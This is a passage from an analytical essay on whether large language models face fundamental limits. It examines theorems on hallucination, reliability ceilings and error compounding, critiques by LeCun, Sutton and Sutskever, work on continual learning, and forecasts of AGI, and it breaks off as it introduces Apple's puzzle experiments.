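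Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, strengthened the negative theorem and explained why it matters little in practice. They proved that a single set of acceptable answers exists on which every possible language model fails infinitely often. But these failures can still be rare. Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, and so on, halving at each step. A model that answers only the first 20 questions correctly fails on infinitely many questions, yet it gives a wrong answer less than once in a million queries.

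Their positive theorem is that, with good enough data and a suitable algorithm, the probability of hallucinating can be as close to zero as anyone likes. But the theorem assumes nothing about how the answer to one question relates to the answer to another, so in the worst case the training data has to contain the answer to nearly every question that users are likely to ask, and nobody has such data. The theorem does show that diagonalisation cannot explain the errors LLMs make today, and that we should look for the causes in the models' data and training.

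### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives a more informative argument, based on statistics. It concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which nobody can work out from other facts.

Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are about people whose birthdays appear only once. If one statement is removed at random, there is a one-in-five chance that the other 999 don't include that person's birthday. So about a fifth of new birthday statements should be about people whose birthdays are missing from the training text. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953.

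If a model faithfully imitates such text, about a fifth of its birthday statements will be about these people. It has no information about when they were born, so it picks a date at random, which is wrong 364 times out of 365. The model therefore hallucinates on about 20% of its birthday statements, even though its training data contained no errors.

"Faithfully imitates" here means that the model is calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when she predicts a 30% chance of rain. Similarly, Kalai and Vempala call a model calibrated if the pieces of information it generates with a given probability appear, on average, about that often in real text. They proved that the hallucination rate is at least the share of facts seen once in training, minus the model's miscalibration and two corrections. One correction is small if there are far more possible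 falsehoods than facts, and the other shrinks as the training data grows. They assume that no unseen fact is much more likely than the rest.

They warn against reading the theorem as proof that hallucination is inevitable. It gives no statistical reason for models to invent the titles of academic articles, because most titles appear many times in a large collection of text. It also gives none for errors about facts that follow rules, such as whether 572 is smaller than 120,523. If LLMs make either kind of mistake, the cause is something else, and a better model may avoid it.

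Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that respond to prompts and may say "I don't know". Their proof turns a model into a judge of whether statements are true. Give the judge a mixture of half true statements and half random false ones, and have it accept a statement if the model assigns it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible false statements. If the judge makes many mistakes, the model must generate many falsehoods:

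generation error ≥ 2 × judging error − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements and δ measures miscalibration. If a model has no information about one person's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates the same probability, its judge rejects them all and is therefore wrong about the true half of the mixture. The judging error is 1/2, so by the bound the generation error is at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, which is also how often a random guess at a birthday is wrong.

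For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on the error rate that is close to the share of training examples stating a fact that appears only once in the training data. With 100 million examples, a share of 20% and perfect calibration, their formula gives an error rate of at least 18%. Unlike many of the theorems about circuits, this one gives a substantial bound at realistic sizes.

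But the bound applies to base models, which are trained only to predict text. Kalai and colleagues point out that anyone can build a system that never hallucinates by having it answer questions from a database, use a calculator for arithmetic, and say "I don't know" to everything else. The bound doesn't apply to such a system because it is badly calibrated as a predictor of text. For example, people rarely write that they don't know someone's birthday. Further training can also make an LLM less well calibrated. GPT-4's answers to multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

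Kalai and colleagues, several of whom work at OpenAI, attribute much of the hallucination that persists after further training to how models are tested. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses whenever it is unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that says it doesn't know. They propose telling models to answer only if they are more than, say, 90% confident, and giving one point for a correct answer, none for "I don't know" and minus nine for a mistake. A model that is right with probability p then earns an average of p − 9(1 − p) points by answering, which is positive only if p exceeds 0.9. If they are right about the cause, part of the problem comes from how people grade LLMs rather than from a fundamental limit on the models.

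Some other errors come from a poor model. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and correctly found one. Letters in tokens such as "SEE" are hard to count until the model spells them out.

*Innovation* (2026) notes that in Kalai and Vempala's framework, a fact is a statement that belongs to the distribution the training documents come from. In this sense, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. A correct proof of a new theorem would count as a hallucination, so the bound does not establish whether LLMs can discover anything.

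### Two broader theories of limits

In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) try to combine such results into a general argument. They say scaling cannot remove five limits: hallucination, poor use of long texts, weak reasoning, fragile retrieval of documents, and trouble combining language with images. The paper contains a lot of mathematics, but its arguments vary in strength.

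Their main theorem on hallucination repeats the diagonal argument. There is a mistake in the printed proof that every model fails infinitely often. On question k, the proof contradicts the model whose number is the remainder when k is divided by k + 1, but that remainder is always k, so each model is contradicted only once. The theorem is still true, because Xu and colleagues' construction proves it.

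The next result uses the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given computer program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this correctly for every program. Mohsin and colleagues show that a model that always answers yes or no must therefore be wrong about infinitely many programs. If it were wrong about only finitely many, adding a table of the right answers for those programs would produce a system that solves the halting problem. The proof is correct, but it doesn't show that a model must fail on everyday questions such as "Will this loop terminate?", which they treat as cases of the same impossibility. Undecidability rules out a single method that works for all programs. A programmer or an LLM can still see that a particular loop will end, though neither can do so for every program.

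They also argue that a model with a c-bit description can't exactly reproduce a function whose shortest description is longer than c bits. This limit applies to every finite object, including a brain or a library. It restricts how many unrelated facts a model can memorise, but a model that can look things up needs to memorise fewer.

Their estimate of how much data a model needs is less convincing. For m unrelated yes-or-no facts, an error rate ε and a permitted failure probability δ, they claim learning takes at least on the order of (m/ε²) · log(m/δ) examples. Their proof relies on a standard bound on how many examples are enough, which cannot show how many are necessary. If the examples are correct and all facts are equally common, a learner only has to see each fact once, which takes about m · ln(m/δ) random examples. For a million facts, with ε and δ both at 1%, that is about 18 million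 examples, while their formula gives about 180 billion, ignoring an unspecified constant.

To support the claim that creativity and accuracy conflict, Mohsin and colleagues write an equation in which accuracy plus a multiple of creativity equals a fixed capacity, so more of one means less of the other. But in writing the equation this way, they assume the trade-off they need to prove. They also don't explain why a larger model could not have more capacity and improve at both.

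The paper's argument about long texts has a better empirical basis. Training examples rarely require a model to connect words that are very far apart, so it gets little practice at this. The paper proves that if such connections contribute little to training, the model's attention to distant text barely changes from its random starting point. It cites a finding that Llama 3.1, which Meta trained on texts of up to 128,000 tokens, used only about 64,000 effectively. This weakness is real, but it depends on the choice of training data, and the paper suggests changing how models are trained on long texts.

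Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, offers a cleaner theory, in which the ceiling is a property of the task. Let X be the prompt and Y the desired output. H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output before anyone sees the prompt, and I(X; Y) is the amount by which the prompt reduces it. The reliability ceiling is the fraction of the uncertainty that the prompt removes, R* = I(X; Y)/H(Y).

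Suppose a decorator's customers are equally likely to want red, yellow, blue or green walls, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. If one asks for "something cool", blue and green are equally likely, and 1 bit of uncertainty remains. If every request is about this vague, R* is 1/2. The proof uses the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory that processing X cannot add information about Y, so neither a larger model nor a human decorator can overcome this limit.

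An LLM can ask clarifying questions, just as the decorator can ask which colour the customer prefers. Majumdar calls the part of the gap that such questions can close "resolvable" and separates it from a subjective part, which remains because the task has no determinate right answer. For formal proofs, arithmetic and fully specified programs, the prompt determines which answers are correct, so R* equals 1. The theory therefore sets no ceiling below perfection on the tasks people most often use to test reasoning.

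The low ceiling for creative writing measures how well anyone could predict one particular reference text from the prompt, not how well they could write. A great novelist would also fail to write the same story as another great novelist. Majumdar avoids this problem for programs by counting any version that passes the tests as correct, and one could similarly count any story that readers admire as a success.

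Majumdar supports the theory with benchmark results. On mathematics benchmarks where the leading models now score about the same, the top scores are near 100%, while scores on most writing benchmarks have levelled off well below the maximum. This fits the theory, but it would also happen if judges of writing rarely gave full marks. It is also weak evidence about whether people would do better.

### Is human behaviour too hard to learn?

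The most ambitious theorem appears in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), where Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues argue that building a human-like system by learning from data is intractable. They accept that human thinking may be a form of computation, but claim that nobody could find the right program from examples in a feasible amount of time.

In this thought experiment, an engineer has excellent machine-learning methods and free access to examples of human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. The engineer must find a program, within a fixed length limit, that behaves like a human meaningfully more often than chance would. This standard is much less demanding than perfect imitation of a person.

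The proof starts from a problem known to be hard. Given examples from an unknown source, and a guarantee that either some short program fits the source perfectly or no short program does meaningfully better than chance, the task is to find out which is true. If the engineer had a fast learning method that always worked, she could run it on the examples and test the resulting program on new ones. If the program beat chance, a perfect short program would have to exist, and if it did not, there would be none. Her method would therefore solve the hard problem quickly. But that problem is at least as hard as everything in NP, a large class that most computer scientists believe contains problems with no fast solution, so such a method almost certainly does not exist.

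Michael Guerzhoy replied in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, also in 2024, that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about where the examples come from. The reduction needs a method that works for any source of examples, including one constructed to hide a hard puzzle. Human behaviour is one particular source, and to show that it is hard to learn, van Rooij and colleagues would have to prove that it resembles the difficult cases.

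This objection is decisive against the theorem as a proof about LLMs. Otherwise the same reasoning would show that nobody could train a program to recognise cats. The learning problem is just as hard if we replace "situations and human behaviour" with "photographs and correct labels" and allow the labels to follow any rule. Programs can recognise cats because real photographs and labels have a structure that learning methods can exploit. LLMs also already predict human text far better than chance. The theorem is about how difficulty grows with the size of the problem, so this success does not refute it, but it suggests that at least this part of human behaviour is not among the hard cases.

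Guerzhoy identifies two obstacles to repairing the proof. It would need a precise mathematical definition of "human-like" to specify which sources of behaviour count. It would also need to account for the biases of a particular learning system, meaning the kinds of pattern it learns most easily, because a method that is hopeless at learning arbitrary rules may be very good at learning the kinds of rule that people follow. Neither obstacle shows that LLMs can learn everything people do, and the conclusion might be true even though this proof doesn't establish it.

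### One per cent error over a hundred steps

LeCun has made a simpler argument in talks since 2023. If each token an LLM writes has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. That probability falls exponentially as n grows, and he concluded that fixing the problem would require a major redesign.

With an error rate of 1% per step, the chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 36.6%. For 1,000 steps it is about 0.004%. The calculation is right if every step has the same error rate, errors are independent, and no one corrects them.

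Majumdar has since proved a more careful version. It assumes that every step has at least a probability ε of an unacceptable error, however well the model has done so far, and that later text never undoes earlier mistakes. The chance of success over L steps is then at most e^(−εL), where e ≈ 2.718. Many tasks violate the second assumption. For example, a model that writes a wrong line in a calculation can notice it, start again and still give the right answer. Majumdar also proves that a checker that catches and repairs mistakes as the model writes slows the decline. He argues that this works better for code, where many errors can be checked locally, than for poetry, where a word's quality may depend on later lines.

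Small reductions in e can also greatly lengthen the tasks a system can complete. A system with a 1% error rate per step has an even chance of completing about 69 steps, because 0.99⁶⁹ is about one half. At 0.1%, it has an even chance of completing about 693, so raising single-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% makes the feasible task ten times as long. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Akshit Sinha and colleagues use this relation to explain why progress may look slow on short tests while the length of feasible tasks grows quickly.

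They also tested how well models carry out long tasks when the models already know what to do. They gave each model a list of words with numbers attached, told it at every turn which words to look up, and asked it to keep a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge. Larger models kept the total right for many more turns than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones were almost perfect on a single turn.

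LeCun's formula was too optimistic in one respect, because accuracy per step fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues gave models histories with mistakes inserted. The more mistakes a history contained, the more likely the model was to make another. Using a larger model did not fix this, but reasoning models that worked through each turn before answering largely avoided it. A thinking version of GPT-5 carried out more than 1,000 steps in a single turn.

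Another remedy is to repeat each step and take a vote. Suppose three independent attempts at a step each have a 1% chance of error, and the system accepts the majority answer. At worst, the vote fails whenever at least two attempts are wrong, which has probability 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. The chance of completing 100 steps rises from 36.6% to about 97%, but the system needs three times as much computation.

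Voting at every step matters. If the system made three complete attempts at all 100 steps and compared only the results, at least two would be right 30% of the time, which is worse than a single attempt. This is because voting makes the more likely outcome even more likely, and an attempt at the whole task is more likely to fail than succeed, even though each step is likely to be correct.

The calculation is also valid only if the three attempts fail independently, and they often won't. The model has the same gaps in its knowledge on every attempt, and an ambiguous instruction may mislead it in the same way each time. Suppose half the 1% error rate comes from steps the model always gets wrong and half from random slips. Voting removes nearly all the slips but none of the systematic mistakes, so the chance of completing 100 steps is only about 60%. To do better, the system needs a check that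 does not share the model's mistakes, such as running a program, consulting a source or asking a different kind of model.

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Elliot Meyerson and colleagues tested step-by-step voting on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575. For each move, their system made fresh calls to GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, and gave it only the information needed for that move. The system collected answers until one was three votes ahead of any other, and threw out answers that were unusually long or badly formatted, since these often signalled faulty reasoning. It completed the puzzle without a mistake.

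A standard result about random walks shows why so few votes are enough. If each vote is right with probability p and all the wrong votes agree, the right answer is the first to lead by k votes with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k). With p = 0.99 and k = 3, each move has about a one in a million chance of being decided wrongly, so the system would complete all the moves about 34% of the time. With k = 4, it would succeed about 99% of the time, using roughly four calls per move instead of three. The number of calls needed per step therefore grows only slowly with the length of the task, as long as errors are independent and the right answer is the most likely one.

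The experiment disproves the claim that accumulating errors must prevent LLMs from completing very long tasks, but it does not show that they can manage every long task. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy for the puzzle, which divides into small moves that are easy to compare. Scientific research does not come with a list of steps, two good answers may look different, and an error in the plan may affect everything that follows. The formula cannot settle whether LLMs can plan such work and notice when a plan has failed, so this has to be tested by experiment.

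### Limits that bind people or give way to redesign

None of these arguments meets all four conditions for a fundamental limit below human level. Those most likely to hold for redesigned models also tend to apply to people. The diagonalisation proof uses no particular feature of LLMs, so it would apply to any future model and equally to people. The halting problem applies to both in much the same way. Someone could argue that human minds solve it by some process other than computation, but they would need evidence that people can do this, and people often struggle with quite short programs. Majumdar's ceiling applies to anyone who has only the information in the prompt.

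Arguments based on how LLMs learn or work distinguish them from people more clearly, but developers can change how LLMs learn and work. Kalai and colleagues' bound applies to a calibrated predictor of text, and further training can turn such a predictor into a system that more often admits what it doesn't know. LeCun's formula applies to a system that never checks its work. People would also do badly without checking, which is why accountants reconcile their books and mathematicians ask colleagues to read their proofs.

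The statistical bound meets the condition about realistic problem sizes, but it limits the recall of arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, which no one can deduce by reasoning. Studying these errors therefore doesn't help us learn whether LLMs can reach human-level reasoning.

Van Rooij and colleagues chose a more promising target, because people may not acquire their abilities the way LLMs do. Evolution shaped the human brain before any child began to learn, and it may have supplied something that training on examples can't. But their theorem does not hold for LLMs as used, because it concerns learning from the worst source anyone could construct, while LLMs learn from actual human behaviour. A successful version would have to identify something people do that no feasible amount of data could teach an LLM, and explain how children come to do it.

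## Comparisons with human learning

Other arguments for a limit compare LLMs with children. A child learns by looking around, trying things and hearing fairly little speech, and keeps learning for life, whereas an LLM learns from trillions of words and then largely stops. These arguments don't apply equally to humans, because they start from a difference between humans and LLMs. Their proponents have to show that this difference limits what LLMs can do, and that developers couldn't remove the difference by training the models differently.

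### A child's eyes and the internet's text

LeCun argues that text carries too little information about the world, and for years he has supported this with a calculation. In a 2024 version, given in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, an LLM trains on about 10¹³ tokens of two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes, which would take a person 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds, and LeCun estimates that the optic nerve carries 20 megabytes per second. The child has therefore received about 10¹⁵ bytes, roughly 50 times as much as the model.

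In the November 2026 version of LeCun's comparison, reported by IT之家, the model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens of three bytes each, or nearly 10¹⁴ bytes. The child has still been awake for 16,000 hours, but LeCun now estimates that the optic nerve carries only 2 megabytes per second, which also comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes. The earlier fiftyfold gap is gone because the figure for text grew about fivefold and the figure for the eye shrank tenfold. LeCun still concludes that text alone is not enough, so his conclusion probably never depended on the number of bytes.

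Bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. By LeCun's way of counting, a child who looked at a blank wall for eleven hours would take in 79 gigabytes, the same number of bytes as 26 billion words of text. Fridman objected in 2024 that language is already highly compressed. LeCun replied that language describes the world only approximately, and that people plan physical tasks using mental models that have little to do with words. He may be right, but counting bytes can't show what kind of information text leaves out.

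*Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) notes that blind children learn language largely without trouble, although some studies link sight to faster learning. They also grow up to reason at a human level without any of the visual data that LeCun counted. But they hear, touch things and move around, so a mind may still need some contact with a world outside language. LeCun told Fridman that this contact is necessary, but that a simulated world might be enough.

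His conclusion is also about text alone, and many LLMs now train on images and sound too. If the problem were a shortage of data, video would solve it. In a February 2026 speech reported in the Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*, LeCun said that about every 30 minutes, people upload as much visual data to YouTube as a child takes in over four years. By that estimate, a year of uploads contains about 17,500 times as much visual data as the child takes in over those four years.

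LeCun's deeper objection is that LLM methods don't work well on video. An LLM can give a probability to each of perhaps 100,000 possible next tokens. But even a 100 × 100 greyscale image with 256 shades per pixel has 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, a number with more than 24,000 digits. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* gives his example of a camera panning across a room. The earlier frames don't show what will come into view, so the model predicts a blurry average. If the next object is equally likely to be black or white, the guess with the smallest average squared error is grey, even though the object is never grey.

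LeCun's alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It turns each scene into a more abstract description and predicts that description instead of the pixels, so it can ignore details such as the texture of a carpet. This approach makes sense, but it discards most of the bytes that LeCun counts in visual input.

LeCun wants to use JEPA to build world models, which predict how the world changes, including in response to the system's own actions. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports that a robot running Meta's V-JEPA 2 followed commands to move objects it had never seen before. It also reports that other world models already produce photorealistic images and help to train self-driving cars, and that Google DeepMind is building large generative world models. LeCun thinks developers should stop using generative models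 to understand the physical world, but nobody has yet shown that only one of these approaches can work.

### Too many words

Measured in words, LLMs get far more data than people do. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) estimates that an English-speaking child hears about 10 million words a year. Chinchilla, a 2022 model, trained on 1.4 trillion, which would take a child 140,000 years to hear. People have encountered about 350 million words by college age, according to a figure in *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026). The 20 trillion tokens in LeCun's calculation are about 57,000 times as many. The paper warns that the comparison may mislead, because people hear words in a setting that helps explain them.

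The BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition, tests how well models can learn from about as many words as a child encounters. Its 2024 findings still describe children as far more efficient learners than models. But entries that used more computing power reliably did better on the same limited text, so developers can partly make up for scarce data with computation. *Loop Before You Leap* (2026) cites experiments in which adding images, by contrast, did not reliably improve small models' language and sometimes lowered their grammar scores. This weakens the case that sight explains children's efficiency, though adding captioned images also changes the mix of text, which may account for some of the loss.

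Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI), thinks this inefficiency is a symptom of a more basic problem. In a November 2025 interview, Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He described two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. The other practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well, and will probably have the better career. He said LLMs resemble the first student because developers train them on every programming problem they can find and then generate more.

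One reply is that people begin with an advantage. A teenager may learn to drive in ten hours, but she has been using her eyes for 17 years, and vision and movement had been evolving for hundreds of millions of years before that. Sutskever accepts this for driving, but argues that people also learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably. Evolution can't have prepared them for either, he says, so people may have a better way of learning.

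The argument is plausible but informal. Evolution could have given people more general abilities, such as following cause and effect, that also help in mathematics. Sutskever also considers it possible that neurons do more computation than researchers think, in which case part of the human advantage would be computing power. He takes the existence of people as proof that a machine could learn this well, so his view is about current methods, not machines in general.

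Slow learning puts a ceiling on an ability only where examples run out. They don't run out quickly in mathematics, where a program can check any number of attempts, but they do in a good deal of valuable human work, such as serving one firm's unusual customers or working in a field of research that began last month.

Sutskever divides recent history into an "age of research" from 2012 to 2020 and an "age of scaling" from 2020 to 2025, and he thinks a new age of research has begun. In the age of scaling, companies could spend more on a known recipe and be confident of a better model. Now the supply of text is running out, and he doubts that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models can do. The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) reports that he clarified three days later that scaling will keep bringing improvements and won't stall,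 but that "something important" will still be missing. Many people had taken him to mean that progress was about to stop. His view is close to Ruthenis's, and rising test scores alone can't refute it, though a system that learned new jobs as readily as a person does would refute it.

### Imitation and consequences

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning and Turing Award winner, objects to what LLMs learn from. In a September 2025 interview, Patel's *Richard Sutton*, he argued that an LLM learns what a person would say in a situation, not what would happen if someone acted on it. A squirrel that misjudges a jump finds out at once, but an LLM that gives bad advice gets no such correction. He also said that an LLM has no goal to make one answer better than another, so its supposed knowledge is not knowledge of anything.

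Patel replied that imitation gives a model a starting point from which it can learn by experience. For example, if a correct answer is 20 tokens long and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, a model that picks tokens at random will produce that answer once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts, so reinforcement learning would never have a success to reward. If imitating people's text raises the success rate to once in 100 attempts, the model can start learning from its own successes right away.

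Patel pointed out that models trained this way had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and that they plainly had the goal of solving the problems. Sutton answered that mathematics is different, because a proof only requires working out the consequences of known rules, while the consequences of actions in the world have to be learned. Sutton's exception is large, because it implies that an LLM can acquire a goal and a standard of correctness after it has learned to imitate. Programming is arguably another exception, since a model can learn what its code does by running it, regardless of what people would have said about it. The objection still applies to work such as running a business or raising a child, where results come late and no program can score them.

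When Patel pressed him on why LLMs were the wrong place to start, Sutton agreed that starting from human knowledge need not be bad in principle. He said that in practice it always has been, because researchers become attached to that knowledge and lose to people whose methods learn for themselves. That is a generalisation about research communities, and LLMs may be an exception. In a later episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel argued that fossil fuels will run out too, but burning them did not put civilisation on a dead-end track. He expects LLMs to reach AGI first and then build successors based on Sutton's ideas.

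### Learning on the job

The most concrete difference is that people keep learning. In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) write that AI models learn "essentially nothing" after release. Engineers choose the data, design the training and build a new model when the old one no longer fits. Dupoux and colleagues also argue that bigger training sets can't fix this, because the world keeps changing and always contains cases that no training set included. They propose a system that learns from both observation and action, with a controller that decides when to use each.

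LLMs do learn something in use, since they can apply new facts from their prompts and keep notes to read later. According to one reply in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a whole system can learn continually even if the LLM inside it never changes. Khurram Javed, who founded the company Oak Lab with Sutton, doesn't think this is enough. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 interview, he described people who lose the sense of where their limbs are and can't walk, then relearn over two or three years by watching their feet. Javed thinks a system needs to change its parameters to relearn something so basic.

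Developers could update a model's parameters after every conversation, but the model would start to lose what it had already learned, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. For example, suppose a model with two parameters outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. It has learned w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, so it correctly outputs 1 for the inputs (1, 0). It also outputs 1 for (1, 1), but the correct answer is 3. Ordinary training on this new example raises both parameters equally, to w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1. The model now gives the right answer for (1, 1), but it outputs 2 instead of 1 for (1, 0).

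Sutton calls it "totally curable". Part of his cure is to give each parameter its own learning speed. If w₁ barely moves in the example, training raises w₂ to 2 instead, and the model gets both answers right. It's hard to know which of a trillion parameters to protect, so Sutton and Javed want the network to learn this too. The other part is an algorithm called continual backprop, which keeps adding new units with random parameters so that the network doesn't lose its ability to learn.

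Javed said this could "absolutely" work for LLMs. He said developers couldn't add it to an existing model but could train a new one this way from the start. He also said the parameters of two models from the programming company Cursor, Tab and Composer, already change in use. Cursor collects data from many users and updates a shared model in batches, which reduces forgetting but doesn't let individual users teach the model things specific to them.

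Sutton and Javed have not yet shown that their solution works in a large LLM, though they hope to within a couple of years. They also have a company to fund, and they gave the interview to an investment firm. But they are among the sharpest critics of LLMs, and even they describe the lack of continual learning as a gap in the algorithms that they expect to close, so it is unlikely to be a fundamental limit.

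### Lacking an ability and being unable to acquire it

All these comparisons describe something that LLMs lack now. Inferring a ceiling from them requires a reason why LLMs can't acquire it, or can't reach the same results without it. A calculator, for example, multiplies without having learned to as a child does. Sutton himself treats animal learning as an inspiration, not a requirement. LeCun granted in his February 2026 speech that LLMs are strong in programming, mathematics and law, though they don't learn these subjects the way people do.

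David Manheim, a researcher who writes about AI risk, accuses sceptics of believing in an "intelligence of the gaps". He says they keep finding tasks where people still do better and treat each as the essence of intelligence. LeCun's record partly supports this charge. In 2024 he told Fridman that LLMs could reason and plan only in a very primitive way, if at all. Two years later he listed domains where language supports reasoning and LLMs do well. But the charge doesn't apply to every gap. LeCun was already using his example of the teenage driver in 2024, and it still holds. Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles, and billions more in simulation, to learn what Transformer's reporter learned in about 50 hours.

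Manheim adds that it would be a strange coincidence if the limit to AI lay just below human intelligence. This has some force as an argument about machines in general, since brains are physical objects and show that human-level thought is possible. But it doesn't show that LLMs in particular can reach that level. Many early flying machines failed to fly, even though birds had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible.

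The critics are now trying to build what they think LLMs lack, and the argument depends partly on how much their designs differ from LLMs.

| Company | What the founders think LLMs lack | What they are trying | Would the result be an LLM? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AMI Labs (LeCun) | An understanding of what actions lead to | World models that predict abstract states | Probably not |
| Oak Lab (Sutton and Javed) | Learning that continues in use | New learning algorithms, with planning to follow | Possibly, at least at first |
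| SSI (Sutskever) | Reliable generalisation | Undisclosed | Unknown |

If Oak Lab's method worked on a transformer that still predicted text, most people would say that LLMs had improved. LeCun could fairly say he had been right about the architecture if AMI Labs succeeded where LLMs had stalled. But he is less absolute than his slogans suggest. He said in June that building better language models could be one path beyond today's limitations, though "kind of a slow way", according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026).

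### If LLMs need a successor

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), Scott Alexander disputes the common inference that human-level AI must be far away if LLMs can't reach human level. He uses a rule of thumb that the wait for a discovery will be about as long as the time since the last one of similar importance. If AGI requires a discovery as important as the transformer, which appeared nine years earlier, he expects the discovery to take another nine years, with a 25% chance that it comes within three. If it requires one as important as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, he expects 16 years, with a 25% chance of five or fewer.

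He also argues that a new method would catch up with LLMs quickly. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but companies spent most of that time scaling up, and they already have the computers. If LLMs stopped improving, the leading companies would spend a few confused months trying existing proposals, and then progress would continue "from wherever it left off". He therefore thinks the best way to forecast progress is to extrapolate from LLMs, even if a different method produces the later advances.

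The first part supports the modest conclusion that a ceiling on LLMs wouldn't guarantee decades without AGI, but not the idea that the delay would be short. By the same rule, there is a 75% chance that the discovery takes more than three years and a 50% chance that it takes more than nine. The estimate also assumes that one discovery is enough. If AGI needed two independent discoveries, each with a 25% chance of arriving within three years, the chance of both arriving by then would be about 6%. Dupoux and colleagues alone list three roadblocks to autonomous learning.

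Alexander's argument about computers is stronger. Sutskever told Patel that AlexNet, the image-recognition system that helped start the deep learning boom, ran on two graphics chips, and that no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. So a small group can test a new idea, and a large company can then scale it up. But Sutskever agreed with Patel that the transformer became the standard only as researchers confirmed its value at larger and larger scales. Having the computers shortens that process, but researchers still have to go through it.

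Data may not carry over as easily. LLMs could start with text that people had spent centuries writing, but a system that learns from its own actions has to collect its experience, which takes time in the physical world, as Waymo's mileage suggests. Such a system might also start out much less capable than the best LLMs. It could learn from their output or use them as tools, but whether it could then start at their level depends on a design that nobody knows yet.

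The few confused months are the least supported part of Alexander's argument. LeCun told Fridman that he and his colleagues at Meta had spent about ten years trying to make systems learn by predicting video, which he called a complete failure, before turning to JEPA. Many of the existing proposals may need similar work, and Alexander himself says that the leading companies won't risk pursuing them while scaling still works. Startups have begun to pursue them instead, and LLMs may speed up the research, as Alexander expects. Sutskever, who believes that something important is missing and is spending $3 billion to find it, estimated that a system that learns like a person is five to twenty years away. Five years would hardly count as a delay, but twenty would mean waiting until around 2045.

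## Controlled experiments on reasoning

LeCun, Sutton and Sutskever infer what LLMs lack from how LLMs learn. Experimenters can look for the gap more directly by giving models larger and harder versions of the same problem until they fail. This shows where those models failed on that test. To infer a ceiling, one also has to show that the models failed because they lacked an ability, and that better models would still lack it.

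### Failing a test and lacking an ability

Machines that do well on a task often make mistakes that no person would make. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, asks when such mistakes reveal a deep difference in ability and when they are superficial. He uses cognitive science's distinction between competence and performance, which *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) traces to the linguist Noam Chomsky. Competence is the internal knowledge behind an ability, and performance is what a system visibly does when using it. Someone who knows how to do long division may still get a 30-digit division wrong because she loses her place, while a student who has memorised the answers may pass the test without knowing how to divide.

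A single failure is therefore weak evidence that a system lacks an ability, but several failures together can be stronger evidence. Suppose a system that has the ability would still fail a third of the tests for irrelevant reasons, such as a confusing answer format. It would fail four tests with unrelated flaws only once in 81 cases, so four such failures would be good evidence that it lacks the ability. Four failures on tests with the same flaw would be little better evidence than one.

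### Apple's four puzzles

The best-known experiment of this kind came from Apple in June 2025. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, chose puzzles over mathematics benchmarks because they could adjust the difficulty precisely, and because models may have seen benchmark problems in training. They used four puzzles:

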